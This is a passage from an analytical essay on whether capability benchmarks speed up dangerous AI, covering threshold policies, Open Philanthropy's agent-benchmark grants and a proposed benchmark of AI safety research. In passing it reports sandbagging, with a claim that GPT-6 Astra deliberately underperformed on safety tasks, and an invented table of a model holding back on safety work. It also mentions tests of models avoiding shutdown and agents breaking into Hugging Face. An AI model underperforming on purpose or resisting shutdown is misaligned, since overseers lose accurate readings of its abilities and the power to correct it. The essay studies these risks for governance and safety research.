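A law or company policy that restricts dangerous AI has to say which AI is dangerous, so "you need some way of defining thresholds". A rule that takes effect only at a certain score is also easier to pass, because people who believe AI will never reach that score give up nothing by agreeing, and people who fear it will are protected if it does. There is good evidence that developers write policies this way. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, in a passage quoted by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, describes tests of whether a model could gather resources and avoid being shut down, using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Another risk framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and calls for developers to suspend work on any model in the red zone until they have reduced the risk. These policies are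 weaker evidence that developers will stick to the thresholds. The best evidence would be a dangerous model that a developer held back because of its score, and nobody in the discussion offered an example.

Thresholds also require a test that still works when models get near them. In a later call for proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. Some of the relevant tests were already at or close to saturation. If all the leading models score 97%, whether one crosses a 99% threshold depends on a handful of tasks.

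**Officials and sceptics need evidence.** Many people outside the field consider AI a fad, and some policymakers would regulate it much more strictly if they expected it to matter. Arguments about future systems rarely persuade them. A public record of predictions and scores might, because sceptics who predicted that no model would soon pass a test can see whether they were right. Open Philanthropy cites preliminary evidence for this. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts who were worried about AI and experts who were not made similar predictions about ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU, but still disagreed about the danger. The funder thought that harder and more realistic tests could change people's minds. The tournament result also suggests that another ordinary benchmark would do little to resolve the disagreement.

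A commenter who partly agreed with this defence pointed out that doubters convinced by a benchmark may also decide to invest. Others doubted that politicians can predict which result would change their minds, and thought that many of the tests were really meant to persuade technology workers. Epoch AI writes that cybersecurity benchmarks arguably provided warning signs even before AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If so, too few people acted on those signs to prevent the break-in.

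**Developers already have targets.** AI companies have their own internal tests and can buy more. On this view, an extra public benchmark gives outsiders a lot of information and developers almost nothing new. Artificial Analysis lists more than thirty benchmarks besides Humanity's Last Exam, on subjects from legal work to physics, and anyone looking for a score to raise could use those.

The funding of FrontierMath is the best evidence against this defence. OpenAI paid for hundreds of new problems and later for harder ones, although it already had plenty of mathematics to test its models on. One rough estimate in the forum put the benchmark's cost at $400,000 to $2 million. The purchase fits the critics' argument that hard, reliable tests are much scarcer than training data, although OpenAI may mainly have wanted a credible way to advertise its progress. The defence is convincing for a benchmark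 that resembles thirty others, but less so for one that its makers present as harder than anything before it.

### Is the information worth the acceleration?

The argument in all of these replies is that the information from a capability benchmark is worth more than its side effect on general capabilities, not that there is no side effect. Open Philanthropy had already made its decision on the same basis.

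In late 2023 Open Philanthropy offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million for benchmarks of AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking many actions on a computer. It wanted to know whether agents could soon replace people in large professions, cause large-scale destruction, or greatly speed up research, especially AI research. In its call for proposals, it acknowledged that such benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI, but concluded that "the risks, while real, were outweighed by the benefits".

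The slides for the programme, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, include a question that uses the 2022 term: "What about the capabilities externalities?" According to the slides, builders can sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing the benchmark. The presenter personally thought that, for most benchmarks, agreement about AI's abilities and better governance would outweigh the acceleration of AI capabilities.

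The 2022 test would have favoured projects that measure how safely models behave over projects that measure how well they work. Open Philanthropy's rules reversed this. They excluded tests of alignment, ethics or fairness. They also excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, because the funder wanted to find out what agents can do when they don't refuse.

Before launching the programme, Ajeya Cotra, who led it, asked 47 experienced people in the field whether it would do more good than harm. She told them that she expected it to bring superhuman AI closer. Thirty replied:

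| Overall view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 supporters would have been a narrow majority of the 47. However, Cotra chose the 47 herself, the survey was not anonymous, and she had a lot of influence over the field's funding. One reader thought an independent party should have run the survey. The respondents were also less comfortable with the idea than the totals suggest, since only 16 said their first instinct was to like it and 11 said they felt torn.

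One respondent with no overall view saw a good chance that such tests would give people a false sense of security, and knew of no workable plan for what to do once a test showed dangerous capabilities. Another leaned positive but objected to large experiments. Small training runs seemed fine to them, but spending $5 million to train a leading model on a wide range of games seemed bad.

The new criterion resembles the formula that a critic of the 2022 test had proposed in January 2023, with the value of information in place of safety progress:

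value = benefit of the information − X × acceleration of AI

Information has a benefit only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose that a benchmark has a 10% chance of persuading a government to delay a dangerous system by six months. The expected delay is about 18 days, so the benchmark is worth publishing even if publication also brings the system forward by a week. With only a 2% chance, the expected delay would be about four days, and publishing wouldn't be worth it. Nobody knows the real numbers for any benchmark, but anyone defending one has to show that a particular person or institution would act differently after seeing the score.

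By this criterion, RE-Bench has the best claim of the three, because it tests a skill that could make progress run out of control, and METR's reports reach people who have to judge that risk. Humanity's Last Exam has a weaker claim. It states that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", so a policymaker who sees a score of 60% still doesn't know whether the model can do anything dangerous. Open Philanthropy's call excluded benchmarks that test a model's written answers to questions, and named MMLU as an example.

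The public learns much the same from FrontierMath whether or not OpenAI has a copy of the problems, but having a copy makes it easier for OpenAI to use the benchmark in development. A fully independent benchmark would therefore have kept most of the benefit and done less to accelerate capabilities. One commenter who defended FrontierMath overall thought the benefits of informing the world probably outweighed the harm from acceleration, but still called Epoch AI's handling of the funding a mistake.

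Keeping tests private is becoming more common for other reasons. Artificial Analysis now takes 60% of its index from benchmarks with private questions or answers. Privacy limits what developers can learn from a test, though they still see their scores and can work on the skill it measures.

People tend to judge their own work too kindly, and the new criterion doesn't guard against this as the stricter version of the old one was meant to. A funder who wants a benchmark, or an organisation commissioned to build one, has a strong motive to judge it kindly, though Open Philanthropy did at least ask other people first.

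Open Philanthropy's preferences may make the side effect larger. It favoured benchmarks whose hardest tasks are "consequential", and its call mentions a proposal to test whether an AI can make a million dollars. Success at such a task would be a warning that is hard to dismiss, but the task is also an attractive target because companies would like to sell a model that could do it. The call also favoured tests that give partial credit and progress steadily from easy tasks to hard ones. These features help forecasters see a dangerous ability coming and help developers see which of their changes are working.

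### A benchmark that developers should chase

The builders of Humanity's Last Exam and RE-Bench presented them as ways to measure AI, and the benchmarks' defenders hoped that developers would gain little from having another target. In November 2026, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposed a benchmark of how well AI systems do AI safety research, on which developers would deliberately compete. Hillclimbing is slang for working steadily to raise a score.

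The proposal starts from AI companies' main plan for alignment, which is to use AI systems to speed up safety research. AI systems are easiest to trust with tasks that produce a number anyone can check, because a wrong or dishonest answer earns no points. One example is an auditing game, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw that an investigator must find. If AI systems did more of this work, people would have more time to decide which problems matter and to interpret surprising results.

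Companies are already automating measurable tasks in capabilities research, and several benchmarks track AI's ability to improve AI. Safety research has benchmarks only for particular parts of the field, such as auditing. frmsaul wants a large benchmark that covers the whole field, so that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would compete to build the best AI safety researcher. Their demand for training tasks would also support the start-ups that make those tasks.

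The benchmark could also show researchers which tasks they can safely hand to which model, and expose sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. frmsaul notes that OpenAI recently caught GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks.

In a footnote to the proposal, frmsaul accepts that a fair amount of safety research also advances capabilities, and gives learning from human feedback as the standard example. But he argues that so much talent and money already goes into capabilities research that the extra effect on capabilities would probably be small compared with the benefits.

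The benchmark would have trouble with the X-Risk Sheet. frmsaul's examples of suitable tasks include reinforcement learning from rare rewards and improving small models after their initial training. Capabilities researchers already study both, which suggests a tick under question 11. Research also requires reasoning and planning, which question 12 lists. Education strongly predicts how well people do research, which suggests a tick under question 13. No benchmark that covers safety research as a whole seems able to meet the stricter 2022 standard.

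Researchers could check the weaker standard with the excess formula, using a benchmark of capabilities research as the measure of capability. In the following invented example, each extra point on capabilities research usually comes with 0.8 extra points on safety research. Changes are relative to the first model.

| Model | Capabilities research | Safety research | Usual change in safety research | Excess |
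|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 40% | | |
| Trained on a broad mix of research tasks | 70% | 60% | +16 | +4 |
| Trained mainly on auditing games | 55% | 56% | +4 | +12 |
| New model that holds back on safety work | 70% | 36% | +16 | −20 |

The broadly trained model has the highest safety score, but most of its gain would have come with better research skills anyway. The auditing specialist scores slightly lower, but its gain beyond what better research skills would bring is three times as large. The last model is as good at capabilities research as the broadly trained one but far worse at safety research, which is a warning sign. It might be sandbagging, or its developer might have neglected safety tasks during training.

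Nobody has published such a comparison for a broad benchmark of safety research, because no such benchmark exists yet. One commenter in the earlier dispute expected a large overlap, and thought tests of automated machine-learning research would be a decent guide to when AI could also automate much of safety research. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a commercial benchmark from November 2026, may provide some data. It tests models in eleven areas, including both alignment and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. The best model scores only 12% overall.

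A better research agent would not necessarily do safety research, either. Suppose a company gives 5% of its agents' time to safety and the rest to capabilities. If training on the new benchmark makes the agents 20% more productive at every kind of research, both kinds speed up by 20% and the ratio between them stays the same. For the benchmark to help, the agents must become better at safety research in particular, or the company must give them more of it to do. A leaderboard might encourage companies to assign more safety research if it makes that research easier and more prestigious, but it doesn't require them to.

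frmsaul's defence is strongest for the skills that all research shares, such as programming and running experiments. Companies already spend heavily on these, so one more benchmark would add little acceleration. For the same reason, it would add little safety: the companies' agents would acquire those skills anyway. The benchmark would do the most good with tasks that companies have less reason to train for, such as finding a hidden goal in a model. frmsaul concedes that some of the most important problems are hard to turn into a score at all, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.
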